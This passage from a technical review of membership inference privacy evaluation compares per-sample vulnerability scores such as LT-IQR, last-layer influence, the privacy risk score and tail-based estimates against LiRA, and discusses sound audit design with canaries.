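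*Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) tests whether four scores from a partly trained model predict which samples the finished model will memorize. Three worked well, including the loss, even though the researchers measured it before the model had memorized those samples. A developer could therefore protect the samples before the model memorizes them. The fourth score, Mahalanobis distance, did not work well. It measures how unusual a sample's features are and underlies the leverage results for linear regression.

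LT-IQR requires losses recorded during training, so an outside auditor who receives only the final parameters cannot compute it. Recording adds little time: an epoch took 20.9 seconds without it and 21.1 seconds with it. When training used randomly cropped and flipped images, running the model again on the unaltered ones raised this to 24.8 seconds.

The score also ranks samples without giving a threshold for exposure, which Pollock and colleagues list as a limitation. To find 86% of the vulnerable images in the main experiment, a developer would have had to flag a fifth of the training data, and most of the flagged images would not have been vulnerable. Pollock and colleagues suggest that the average LT-IQR might serve as a measure of a whole model's risk, since it rose with LiRA's success across their five experiments taken together. Their three CIFAR-10 networks don't fit that pattern.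 ResNet-20 had the highest average LT-IQR of the three, at 0.64, but LiRA detected the smallest share of its members, so the same average can evidently correspond to different levels of risk in different networks.

Pollock and colleagues also compared LT-IQR with attacks that use only a few shadow models. They used the broader label, which counts a member as vulnerable if any of three shadow-model attacks detects it. LT-IQR had a precision of 93% in the top 1%. LiRA with 16 shadow models had 99%, although the comparison favours LiRA because its full version helped to define the label. RMIA, which was designed to need fewer shadow models, reached 96% with two. A developer who didn't keep the losses could therefore do at least as well by training two more models, which is practical for an image classifier but hardly for a large language model.

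Another experiment shows that the direction of the loss ranking can change, with high-loss samples less vulnerable than average. Differentially private training usually limits, or clips, the size of each sample's gradient and then adds noise. Pollock and colleagues trained networks with clipping but no noise, relaxed the FPR to 1%, and flagged the top 5%. Under the stricter clipping, the high-loss ranking had a precision of 1%. This was well below chance, since the reported recall figures imply that about 3.5% of members were vulnerable. Clipping probably kept the network from memorizing the hardest samples, which left them with high losses and little exposure. LT-IQR still had a precision of 15%.

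### Scores from the last layer

An auditor who has the finished model and the training data, but no record of the training, can try to estimate the effect of removing a sample. This is the approach of Dorseuil and colleagues, whose analysis of linear regression traced exposure to unusual features combined with a poor fit. Instead of retraining, they calculate approximately how far the parameters would move if the sample were gone and how much its loss would then rise. The estimated rise is

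gᵀ H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to the parameters and H is the curvature of the total training loss. H⁻¹g approximates the shift in the parameters, and multiplying by g again turns that shift into a change in the sample's own loss. In the *influence* score, H includes the curvature contributed by the sample itself. The *Newton-step* score leaves that contribution out, as a model trained without the sample would.

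For linear regression the two scores reduce to

influence = 2e²h

Newton step = 2e²h/(1 − h),

where e is the trained model's error on the record and h is the record's leverage within the training data, which lies between 0 and 1. With an error of 1 and a leverage of 0.1, the influence score is 0.20, the Newton-step score is 0.22, and the true rise in the loss is 0.23. With a leverage of 0.9, the scores are 1.8 and 18, but the true rise is 99. Both scores badly underestimate the effect of removing an extreme outlier, the influence score far more so. That does less harm than it might seem, because an auditor who only wants a ranking needs the order of the scores and not their size.

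A deep network has far too many parameters for H to be convenient. But its last layer is usually a linear model that takes the features computed by the earlier layers and turns them into predictions. Dorseuil and colleagues treat those features as fixed and apply the formulas to the last layer alone. For a classifier with two labels, the influence score then simplifies to

(1 − p)² · q,

where p is the probability of the correct label and q measures how unusual the sample's last-layer features are compared with those of the other training samples. Among samples with equally unusual features, this gives the same order as sorting from the highest loss. Between samples with the same loss, q decides. The prediction error still has a strong pull. A sample with a confidence of 0.99 needs a q one hundred times as large as a sample with a confidence of 0.90 to get the same score.

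The last-layer score leaves out anything the earlier layers learned from the sample. To test whether this matters, Dorseuil and colleagues also calculated the influence score for the full network in two of their settings. On CIFAR-10, the full-network score took more than two hours per model to calculate, compared with 30 seconds for the last layer, and was worse at finding the most exposed images. But the full-network calculation worked only with a heavy numerical correction that distorts the estimates, so the earlier layers may still contain useful information.

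Their test compares the scores with a different ground truth than Pollock and colleagues used. For each of eight combinations of data and model, they trained 200 shadow models on random halves of the data, then computed each sample's *attack success rate*, which is how often LiRA correctly guesses its membership across those models. A rate of 50% is no better than random guessing. This rate is much closer to per-sample vulnerability than a single verdict is.

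They then took the 1% of members with the highest success rates and measured what fraction of them ranked in the top 5% by each score. Random flagging would give a recall of 5%. The figures are averages over 16 target models. The loss ranking again puts the highest losses first.

| Data and model | Final loss | Newton step | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 53.7% | 62.8% | 62.2% |
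| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 23.5% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| Blood-cell images, last layer on frozen DINOv2 | 74.3% | 90.4% | 87.1% |
| California house prices, neural network | 52.2% | 74.9% | 75.5% |
| California house prices, ridge regression | 12.3% | 13.3% | 13.2% |
| Energy use of buildings, neural network | 12.5% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| Film-review sentences, fully trained BERT | 28.2% | 28.8% | 28.8% |
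| Film-review sentences, last layer on frozen BERT | 10.7% | 8.2% | 8.9% |

DINOv2 is a pretrained image model and BERT is a pretrained language model. "Frozen" means that Dorseuil and colleagues trained only a new last layer, called a linear probe.

The last-layer scores beat the loss in seven of the eight rows, most clearly on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the neural network for house prices. On the fully trained BERT and the ridge regression, the differences are much smaller than the variation between target models. The energy dataset is so small that its top 1% contains only about seven records, and the recall varies widely from one model to the next. Loss does best on the BERT linear probe, where Dorseuil and colleagues suspect that the model learned very little, since its training loss hardly fell.

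The ridge regression result is surprising because the model is close to the linear one that the theory describes. A simple regression on thousands of records probably exposes almost nobody, so nearly every success rate is close to 50% and most of the order within LiRA's top 1% is noise. The few records that stand out are easier to find. When Dorseuil and colleagues compared the top 0.1% of each ranking, the influence score identified 38% of LiRA's most exposed records and the loss identified 6%.

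In a ninth setting, a ResNet-50 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, the loss had slightly higher recall, at 22%, than the Newton-step score (about 18%) and the influence score (19%). The differences were again smaller than the variation between models. Some of these networks fitted 99% of their training images, and LiRA's average success rate was 83%, so a large share of the images was exposed. Dorseuil and colleagues suggest that once a network fits nearly everything, the remaining loss on a training sample no longer reflects how difficult the sample was to learn. The leverage scores were almost redundant here, since their rank correlation with the loss was 0.91, compared with 0.59 on CIFAR-100. The large last layer also required a cruder approximation of the curvature.

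Dorseuil and colleagues also used loss to rank samples that the target model had not trained on, and checked the ranking against the success rates in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the loss ranking had a recall of 75% for these held-out images, compared with 54% for members. On CIFAR-100, it had 43%, compared with 24%. Adding leverage also raised the held-out recall, to 79% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Memorization doesn't affect the loss of a held-out sample, so that loss measures difficulty directly, and its higher recall supports the idea that difficulty is the useful part of the loss. A developer can use held-out losses before deciding whether to add a record to the training data, but an auditor who wants them for existing members has to train at least one more model without those members.

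Computing the last-layer scores for members requires only one trained model. On the blood-cell images, scoring one model took about 15 seconds, while training the 200 shadow models took 50 hours. The scores were less good at finding the samples most vulnerable to RMIA and to the classifier attack of Shokri and colleagues, particularly in regression. Dorseuil and colleagues attribute this to the scores being designed to estimate how a sample's loss changes when that sample is removed. LiRA uses that change, whereas RMIA is based on what happens when one sample replaces another. The last-layer scores were still better than the loss at finding the samples most vulnerable to RMIA in all cases.

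### Input-loss curvature

Another candidate is input-loss curvature, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value, such as the brightness of each pixel. It is large when small changes to the image sharply change the slope of the loss. In *Curvature Clues*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and Roy used it for membership inference. They estimated it from the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of an image, so the attacker did not need the model's parameters.

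They tested curvature as an attack, not as a ranking of members by vulnerability. Like LiRA, the attack compares a sample's score with "in" and "out" distributions from shadow models. They used 64 shadow models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 52 for ImageNet. Of their two versions, the one with the higher AUC reached 0.93 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.89 for LiRA and 0.82 for the loss attack, but the other version did better at very low FPRs. These results show that curvature carries information about membership when the attacker can calibrate it for each sample, but they don't measure how well a single model's curvature would rank its training data.

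It might do so reasonably well, since training images with high curvature tend to be atypical, with few similar images in the data. But the direction of the score would need care, as it does for loss, because members have lower curvature than non-members on average, while the members most likely to be exposed are probably those with higher curvature.

### Why other studies found that loss predicts vulnerability well

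Some earlier results make the loss look much better. Leemann, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024), in *Is My Data Safe?*, examined more than 20 possible predictors of how well three membership inference attacks work on individual samples. They used vision and language models with up to 53 million parameters and concluded that vulnerable samples can be predicted efficiently. According to Pollock and colleagues, the final loss was the best predictor in that study. Tobaben, Pradhan and colleagues, in *Understanding Practical Membership Privacy of Deep Learning*, found something similar when they fine-tuned large pretrained image classifiers: samples with large gradients at the end of training tended to be the most vulnerable. These samples usually also have high losses, because the gradient at the last layer is proportional to the prediction error.

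Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Pollock and colleagues point out that both of these studies correlated a property with attack success, whereas they themselves looked only at the few most vulnerable samples. A score can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the whole training set and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. On CIFAR-10, Dorseuil and colleagues found that final loss and the Newton-step score each had a rank correlation of 0.81 with LiRA's success rate. But the top 0.1% of images by Newton-step score included 15% of the 0.1% most exposed to LiRA, while the top 0.1% by loss included only 4%. The top 0.1% by full-network influence score included none of them, although that score had the highest correlation, 0.82.

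The same split appears in attacks. Carlini and colleagues found that adding the size of the gradient to their attack raised its AUC but did not improve its performance at low false positive rates. An average over all samples mostly reflects the many in the middle of the ranking, while the privacy risk is concentrated at one end.

This cannot be the whole explanation, though. Pollock and colleagues also computed rank correlations over all members, and on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet28-2 the correlation between final loss and LiRA's ranking was just 0.16. Dorseuil and colleagues used the same dataset, attack and measure but found a correlation five times as high.

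Some of that gap is due to the labels. Dorseuil and colleagues averaged LiRA's success over many models, while Pollock and colleagues used its output on one model, so their labels partly reflect the randomness of a single training run. In a separate experiment, Pollock and colleagues trained up to ten target models with different random seeds and called a sample vulnerable only if LiRA detected it in at least half of them. About 10% of members still qualified, so random guessing would do no better than before, but the precision of the final loss in the top 1% nearly doubled, from 21% to 38%. The precision of LT-IQR, which is computed from the loss trace, had little room to improve and rose from 92% to 96%.

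The models also differ, which may matter more. In Pollock and colleagues' main comparisons, every network fitted more than 99% of its training data. Almost every training loss in such a network is close to zero, so the loss no longer shows most of the differences in difficulty between samples. The correlation between loss and LiRA's ranking was 0.33 for ResNet-20, the smallest of their CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.01 for WideResNet40-4, the largest. Dorseuil and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs rather than 100, and LiRA's average success rate against it was 68%. Their ImageNet result, where every loss-based score did poorly, fits the same pattern.

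High loss is therefore a better warning sign in a model that has not fitted its training data closely. Auditors have most reason to worry about models that have fitted it closely, where the final loss is least useful for identifying exposed samples. Dorseuil and colleagues did not test LT-IQR, so how it compares with the last-layer scores is an open question. The choice often depends on what the developer has kept, because LT-IQR requires the losses from every epoch, while the last-layer scores require only the finished model and its training data.

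## What the spread of losses over members and non-members can show

A developer usually has samples that the model did not train on, which are needed to test its accuracy. Rankings of individual members mostly don't use these non-members. Comparing the two groups shows which outputs are more common among members. Researchers have used that comparison to give each sample a probability of membership and to estimate how exposed a model's training data is overall.

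### The privacy risk score

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, made the most direct proposal for a per-sample metric based on a model's outputs. Their *privacy risk score* is the probability that a sample is a member, given the model's output on it. By Bayes' rule,

score = π · P(output | member) / [π · P(output | member) + (1 − π) · P(output | non-member)],

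where π is the membership prior, the probability before seeing the output that the sample was a member. Song and Mittal usually set π to 0.5, so it cancels. An output that is three times as common among members as among non-members then gives a score of 0.75.

The two probabilities come from a shadow model, whose members and non-members are known. Song and Mittal record its outputs on both groups, separately for each class because a model can be more confident on some classes than on others. They then look up how common the target model's output on a sample is among members and among non-members of that sample's class. Some of their datasets had only about 100 or 200 samples per class, too few to estimate how a list of 100 probabilities is distributed, so they reduce each output to one number.

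That number is the *modified entropy*. Ordinary entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the labels, and it ignores which label is correct. It is zero if the model is certain and right, but also if the model is certain and wrong. Song and Mittal's version is

−(1 − p) log p − Σ qᵢ log(1 − qᵢ),

where p is the confidence and the sum runs over the probabilities qᵢ of the wrong labels. It is zero for a certain, correct prediction and infinite for a certain, wrong one.

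With two labels, the modified entropy is the loss multiplied by 2(1 − p), so both rank samples in the same order. With more labels, it also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. At a confidence of 0.6, the modified entropy is 0.41 if one wrong label gets the other 0.4, and 0.21 if 99 wrong labels share it equally. In practice, using modified entropy instead of confidence rarely makes much difference. Song and Mittal found that attacks based on either measure were 67.1% accurate against an ordinary classifier trained on the Purchase-100 shopping records. On a small dataset of location check-ins, the modified entropy attack was slightly more accurate, at 78.1% compared with 76.3% for confidence.

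To validate the score, they grouped samples into bins by score and compared the scores in each bin with the actual share of members. For three Purchase-100 classifiers, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a measure of the typical error, was between 0.05 and 0.09. Earlier work had measured risk using the output of a neural network trained to recognise members, and that output had an RMSE of about 0.26. The score also did better on Texas-100, a dataset of hospital stays, with an error of 0.08 compared with 0.13 for an ordinary classifier.

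The score was less accurate at the top of its range. On the ordinary Texas-100 classifier, only 85% of the samples with a score of 1 were members. These samples included 21% of all members, which implies an FPR of about 3.6%, far above the 0.1% at which a positive verdict is credible. On the ordinary Purchase-100 classifier, no member scored above 0.8.

### How a memorized sample can get an ordinary score

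The score estimates how likely a sample with this class and output is to be a member, but a sample's vulnerability depends on how much training on it changes the output. For example, an invented class might have 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. In each group, 900 samples are easy and get a low modified entropy whether or not the model trains on them. The other 100 are hard and get a low modified entropy only if the model trains on them.

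| Modified entropy | Members | Non-members | Privacy risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 900 | 0.53 |
| High | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Every member gets a score of 0.53. That is reasonable for the 900 easy members, since training on them changed almost nothing. But the 100 hard members get the same score, even though an attacker who knew how models behave when not trained on them could identify them almost perfectly.

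The score would still pass the binning test. Of the 1,900 samples with a low modified entropy, 1,000 (53%) are members. The test checks whether the scores are right on average over a bin, so it cannot reveal that a bin mixes memorized samples with easy ones.

A sample that the model only partly memorized can get an even lower score. Sample C in the logit-scale example had a confidence of 60% and a likelihood ratio of about 330 in favour of membership. If confidences around 60% are four times as common among the non-members of its class as among the members, C gets a privacy risk score of 0.2.

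LiRA avoids this problem because it models each sample separately, whereas the privacy risk score averages the samples' "in" and "out" distributions over a class. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of this averaging by testing Song and Mittal's attack, which compares a sample's modified entropy with the member and non-member distributions of its class. This amounts to putting a threshold on the privacy risk score. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified 0.1% of members on CIFAR-10, no better than chance, and 1.4% on CIFAR-100, while LiRA identified 8.4% and 27.6%. The attack's weakness did not show in its accuracy, which was 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 77.3% on CIFAR-100.

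Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2021), in *SHAPr*, tested the score by measuring what share of the members that an attack identified had a score of at least 0.5. With the modified-entropy attack, on which the score is based, the share was 82% on Purchase-100, 96% on Texas-100 and 99% on a set of census records. With LiRA, it fell to 64%, 60% and 14% on these datasets, but rose from 57% to 64% on handwritten digits.

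Duddu and colleagues were proposing a rival metric, based on how much each sample contributes to a model's accuracy. Their single cut-off also does not show how well the score ranks the most exposed samples. But the sharp drop on the census records fits the example, because most members LiRA identified there scored below 0.5.

The score carries some information about memorization. Song and Mittal removed individual samples from the Texas-100 training data, retrained the classifier, and measured how much each removed sample's modified entropy changed. On average, the change was larger for samples with higher scores.

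Differences between classes may account for much of that relationship. High scores were concentrated in a few classes, and a class's average score correlated at 0.94 with its generalization error. If 600 of the 1,000 samples in each group of the invented class were hard, instead of 100, the low row would hold 1,000 members and 400 non-members, and every member would score 0.71. A higher score indicates that a larger share of the members with that output are memorized, but all of those members still get the same score.

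The score also depends on what the model's outputs reveal, which can change while the model stays the same. The defence MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to a finished model's outputs. On Texas-100, it cut the share of members with a score of 1 from 21% to 1.4% without changing what the model had memorized.

The score may help an attacker choose targets if they don't know who the members are and can train only one shadow model, but an auditor already knows who the members are. The documentation for *holisticai.security.metrics.privacy_risk_score*, a function in Holistic AI's software library, equates a higher score with a higher risk from membership inference. That is reasonable for groups of samples, but a low score is not evidence that a particular member is safe.

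### The missing tail

The table for the invented class gives a clue to how many samples the model memorized. It has 100 non-members with a high modified entropy but no such members. If both groups came from the same population, about 100 members should also have been hard, so training must have moved them into the low row.

Dodd, Krčo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *The Tail Tells All* to estimate a whole model's vulnerability without shadow models. They later revised the theory and presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*.

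An image classifier's losses are mostly close to zero, but a few are much higher and form a long tail. Dodd and colleagues found that this tail is much heavier for non-members than for members. They attribute the difference to training moving many hard members out of the tail and into the mass of low losses, where they look like easy samples. Consistent with this, the members that LiRA identified at an FPR of 0.1% had low losses on the target model, but their average losses on models trained without them were in the range of the non-members' tail.

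To measure how much of the tail is missing, Dodd and colleagues use the loss attack's ability to recognise non-members:

1. Choose the loss threshold that only 0.1% of members exceed. This share is the attack's false negative rate, since the attack wrongly calls these members non-members.
2. Find the share of non-members whose loss exceeds the same threshold. This is the attack's *true negative rate* (TNR).

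Samples with very high losses are almost all non-members, so the loss attack can identify some non-members with high confidence. The true negative rate (TNR) measures the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies.

It also gives an estimate of how many members have moved. Because members and non-members come from the same population, the share of members that would have exceeded the threshold without training on them is about equal to the TNR. After training, 0.1% of members still exceed it. If training pushed no member upwards across the threshold, the rest must have moved down:

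share of members that moved = TNR − 0.1%.

For example, suppose a model has 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, and 25 members are above the threshold. If 3,000 non-members are above it, the TNR is 12%, and about 2,975 members have moved out of the tail.

LiRA identifies only some of these members, and how many depends on the strength of the attack. Dodd and colleagues ran LiRA with different numbers of shadow models and fitted a straight line through zero for each number. Their results imply a slope of about 0.62 with 64 shadow models, so LiRA would identify about 7.4% of members in the example. They extrapolate to a slope of 0.875 with 256 shadow models. The same trend would reach a slope of 1 at about 512 shadow models, where LiRA would identify as many members as had moved, so the trend probably flattens before long.

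### How well the estimate predicts LiRA's success

Dodd and colleagues tested the estimate on 37 image classifiers across ten architectures and four datasets, running LiRA with 64 shadow models. They fitted one line to all the classifiers and compared the TNR with other statistics fitted in the same way. R² is the share of the variation in LiRA's TPR that a fit explains, and the RMSE is in percentage points of TPR.

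| Statistic | R² | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss attack's TNR | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| RMIA with two shadow models | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| Loss attack's AUC | 0.80 | 6.8 |
| AUC of LT-IQR | 0.80 | 6.8 |
| Gap between training and test accuracy | 0.68 | 8.6 |
| Gap between training and test loss | 0.56 | 10.1 |

The conference abstract gives an error of about 3 points for nine architectures, and the latest version adds a tenth architecture. Statistics that compare averages did worst, which is also a reason not to treat the ratio of test loss to training loss as more than a warning sign. An average cannot show whether training lowered many losses slightly or changed the losses of a few hard samples by a large amount.

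The main advantage is speed. Training the 64 shadow models took a median of 20.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor, while calculating the target model's losses took about three seconds. But finding the slope of the line requires first running LiRA on a range of models. When Dodd and colleagues predicted each architecture's results from those of the others, the error was 3.8 points, hardly more than before. When they did the same for each dataset, it rose to 6.4 points. A line fitted to the image classifiers overestimated the risk for models of text and tabular data, with an error of 9.8 points, so Dodd and colleagues recommend fitting a new slope for each kind of task.

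An error of 3.6 points is small for a model on which LiRA identifies 30% of members, but it is too large to distinguish a model with a TPR of 1% from one with a TPR of 4%. Some of the error comes from fitting a straight line. LiRA's TPR rises faster as the TNR grows, so an exponential curve reduced the error to 2.0 points. A straight line through zero will therefore tend to underestimate the risk for the most exposed models.

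The estimate is more reliable for comparing models trained on the same data. Within each dataset, the rank correlation between the TNR and LiRA's TPR ranged from 0.92 to 0.95. A developer choosing between architectures or training settings could use the TNR to see which is likely to expose more samples, without fitting a line.

The estimate also inherits any flaws in the LiRA results it predicts. Jälkö and colleagues showed that drawing every shadow model's training data from one fixed dataset makes samples look more vulnerable than they are, and that using one threshold for all samples gives them different individual false positive rates.

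### Why language models need a different statistic

The missing tail works as a signal only if training on a hard sample changes the model's output on it drastically. Dodd and colleagues explain when this happens by splitting LiRA's score into two terms. If a sample's "in" and "out" distributions are normal and the model's output on it is s, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log(σ_out/σ_in) + ½ · [(s − μ_out)²/σ²_out − (s − μ_in)²/σ²_in].

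The first part, the *variance-ratio term*, is large if the output varies much less between models trained with the sample than between models trained without it. If σ_out is ten times σ_in, this term alone multiplies the likelihood ratio by ten. The second part, the *mean-shift term*, compares the output's distance from the "out" mean with its distance from the "in" mean, each relative to the spread around that mean.

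In image classifiers, a hard image can get very different losses from models that did not train on it, but nearly all models that did train on it give it a loss close to zero. Both terms are then large, and the image has moved out of the tail.

The results were different for language models. Dodd and colleagues trained five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 10 million and about 1 billion parameters. They trained each on a subset of about 524,000 text sequences from the web. Training on a sequence hardly reduced the variance of the model's output on it, so the variance-ratio term was close to zero and only a small mean shift remained. The losses of members and non-members had nearly the same symmetric distribution, with no heavy tail for members to be missing from.

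Dodd and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, large text collections contain many near-duplicates, so a model may learn most of a sequence's content from other sequences. Second, the loss on a sequence is an average over many tokens (words or pieces of words), most of which carry no sign of membership.

When the distributions differ this little, the loss attack's AUC is a better statistic than its TNR. Suppose that the losses of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and that training lowers every member's loss by a tenth of that spread. The TNR would be about 0.14%, compared with 0.10% if training had no effect. Among 10,000 non-members, the difference is about four samples, which chance could easily produce. The AUC would be 0.528 instead of 0.5. Its standard error with 10,000 samples in each group is only about 0.004, because it uses all the samples, not just those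 in the tail.

The risk can be substantial even with such a small AUC, because most of the spread in losses may come from some sequences being harder to predict than others. Suppose the loss on any one sequence varies between training runs by only a tenth of the overall spread. The same shift is then a full standard deviation for an attacker who compares the loss on each sequence with that sequence's own loss distributions. LiRA would identify about 1.8% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, 18 times as many as by chance. The relationship between AUC and LiRA's success therefore depends on how much difficulty varies in the data, so an auditor cannot assume that a line fitted to one kind of text and model holds for another.

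Across the five GPT-2 models, the AUC predicted LiRA's TPR with an error of 1.8 points. Dodd and colleagues also tested eight models from the Pythia family, with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Running LiRA on these would have taken too much compute, so they used RMIA with four shadow models instead. The AUC explained 86% of the variation in RMIA's TPR, and the TNR only 28%. Both tests used few models, all of them small, and the Pythia test shows only how well the AUC predicts a weaker attack.

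The AUC is less suitable for image classifiers because it also counts small changes in the losses of easy samples. Suppose one classifier moves the losses of 10% of its members out of the tail and leaves the other losses unchanged, while another lowers most losses slightly and moves almost none out of the tail. Both could have an AUC of 0.55, but only the first would expose many members to LiRA at a low FPR.

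To choose between the two statistics, Dodd and colleagues compare the non-members' losses with a normal distribution that has the members' spread. They measure the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and recommend the AUC if the gap is at most 0.5 and the TNR otherwise. The gap was below 0.07 for all the GPT-2 models and between 0.35 and 0.89 for the image classifiers, so the rule can select the AUC even for some image classifiers. On a set of 83 models, about half of them trained with a defence that makes the loss distributions of members and non-members more alike, a cut-off of 0.57 gave an error of 6.0 points, compared with 7.4 for always using the TNR and 7.8 for always using the AUC.

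### Counting exposed samples without identifying them

The TNR can estimate how many members' losses moved because the non-members' losses, as a group, approximate what the members' losses would have been without training. In the invented class, the 100 high values among the non-members imply that about 100 members were memorized, but because those values belong to other samples, they cannot identify which members. If a different 100 of the 1,000 low-scoring members had been memorized, both distributions, the TNR and the AUC would be the same.

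A developer who finds a high TNR can therefore change the training procedure, but cannot use the TNR to decide which records to remove. That decision would require information about each member's difficulty, such as its losses earlier in training or on models trained without it.

An auditor could narrow the search by calculating the TNR separately for each class, or for each hospital that contributed records, as long as the members and non-members in each group are comparable. But the groups cannot be very small. At a false negative rate of 0.1%, only one member in a group of 1,000 has a loss above the threshold, so the estimate depends heavily on that loss.

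## What a sound evaluation of membership privacy requires

LiRA's results depend on how the evaluator runs the attack, but studies that test loss and confidence scores usually treat them as the truth about which samples are exposed. Some common setups would miss a person whose membership is completely public, and others make samples look more exposed than they are.

### Which question a threshold answers

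An attacker who sees a sample's loss has to decide what to compare it with. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye et al.) describes four games that differ in what stays fixed when the evaluator repeats the experiment. Each game needs its own threshold and measures a different kind of leakage.

| What stays fixed | Losses that set the threshold | What the result measures | Members found |
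|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random non-members on random models | Average leakage of a training procedure | 6.6% |
| The model | Random non-members on that model | Leakage of one model, averaged over samples | 6.6% |
| The sample | That sample on models trained without it | Exposure of one sample, averaged over the other training data | 20.4% |
| The sample and all other training data | That sample on models retrained on the same data without it | Exposure of one sample to an attacker who knows all the others | 81.6% |

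The last column comes from attacks on 500 members of the Purchase-100 shopping data at a false positive rate of about 5%. The attacker who knew all the other records found four times as many members as the one who knew only the target sample. Both figures can be right because the attackers had different knowledge.

When the model is fixed, the threshold is the same for all samples, as in the loss attack. An auditor with one model and some held-out data can therefore measure that model's average leakage across samples. Measuring per-sample vulnerability requires the game with a fixed sample, which needs other models. Ye and colleagues found about 450 records, out of 5,000 in the training data, that the sample-specific threshold detected on most target models and the two more general thresholds mostly missed. About 125 records showed the opposite pattern.

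The attacker in these games chooses an acceptable FPR in advance. For an FPR of 5%, the attacker sets the threshold at the loss that 5% of the comparison losses fall below. Many evaluations instead try every threshold and then read off the TPR, which a real attacker could not do without knowing which samples are members.

The members and non-members also have to be comparable. In an example from Ye and colleagues, all members are red and all non-members are blue. An attacker could separate the two groups without using the model, so the test would overstate the leakage. A mismatch can also hide leakage if the attacker sets the threshold on one population and the evaluator tests it on another. The safest design is to take one set of samples and flip a coin for each to decide whether the model trains on it.

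### How a population average can hide an exposed person

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) constructed a deliberately bad defence that passes the usual tests. Their "name and shame" mechanism outputs 1 if the record of one fixed target, such as a particular patient, is in the training data, and 0 otherwise. It is useless as a model and completely reveals the target's membership, but it protects everyone else perfectly because it ignores their records.

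Suppose an evaluator tests it on a dataset D of 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members. The output helps the attacker with only one of the 50,000 records. On all the others the attacker can only guess, which flags members and non-members at the same rate. On average over repeated runs, then,

TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|,

where |D| is the number of records in the test. At an FPR of 0.1%, the TPR is at most 0.102%, so the mechanism looks almost perfectly private. Adding more people to the test makes it look even better, although nothing has changed for the patient. An evaluation that targets the patient's record gives a TPR of 100% at an FPR of 0%.

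Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate, but this does not solve this problem, because the TPR is still a share of the population. Differential privacy in its basic form rules the mechanism out, because adding one record changes the probability of the output 1 from zero to one.

Real models also expose some samples far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They ran LiRA on 19,936 of them, using the other 64 as shadow models, and summarized the same attack scores in two ways.

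The population-level figure comes from setting one threshold per attacked model for all 50,000 images, so that the attack wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the non-members. The attack identified about 4% of the members on average.

The sample-level figures use a separate threshold for each image, set so that the attack wrongly flags the image in at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it. For the most vulnerable image, the true positive rate (TPR) was 99.9%. Someone who read only the population figure would not know that an attacker could detect this image's membership almost every time.

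Knolle and colleagues found the same pattern in medical models, where attacks were almost perfect for some patients even when overall success was close to random guessing. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says "privacy that only works on average has little meaning." The seven datasets in the study included 21,799 electrocardiograms and 377,110 chest X-rays. One patient often contributes several similar records, so an evaluation should measure risk per patient, not per record. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the researchers want developers to assess each patient's risk before releasing a model.

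### Canaries in place of thousands of models

Measuring a low FPR for one sample takes many models. In the experiment with 20,000 models, each image was a non-member for about 10,000 of them, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about ten false positives. With 200 models, each sample would be a non-member for about 100, and a single false positive would mean an FPR of 1%. An evaluator could calculate lower rates from fitted normal curves, but those rates would depend on how well the curves describe rare outcomes.

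Aerni and colleagues therefore proposed a substitute that needs only 64 models. They insert 500 canaries, designed to be about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable real sample, and flip a coin for each canary and model to decide whether the model trains on it. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 serving as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to about 16 false positives. The evaluator can pool the guesses because the canaries should all be about equally vulnerable.

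The choice of canaries makes a large difference. Five hundred random CIFAR-10 images would give roughly the population figure of 4%. The 500 most vulnerable real images gave 63%, compared with 99.9% for the single most vulnerable image, because vulnerability drops steeply down the ranking. Images with randomly chosen wrong labels came close to the figure for the most vulnerable image.

Wrong labels work because a model can't predict them from anything else it has learned. Suppose the canary is a photograph of a cat labeled "truck". A model that didn't train on it will give "truck" a very low probability, while a model that memorized it will give "truck" a high one. The "in" and "out" distributions are then far apart, as for sample B in the invented example. Real datasets also contain such errors. The most vulnerable CIFAR-10 images included people labeled "truck" and unusual but correctly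 labeled images, such as a boat on land.

Learning one canary also must not help the model learn the others. If an evaluator inserted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and would need to memorize less about each picture. Random labels avoid this because there is no pattern to learn.

An audit should use few enough canaries to leave the model otherwise unchanged. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* that a CIFAR-100 classifier's test accuracy fell from 62.3% with clean labels to 61.9% with 1% of the training labels wrong, and to 49.5% with 10% wrong. Aerni and colleagues used 500 canaries, about 1% of CIFAR-10, which lowered the accuracy of an undefended network by only 0.4 percentage points.

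A canary test measures how well a training procedure protects the kind of sample the evaluator considers most vulnerable. It doesn't show which real records are exposed, and Jälkö and colleagues point out that real samples may be more or less vulnerable than the canaries.

### Five defences under a stronger test

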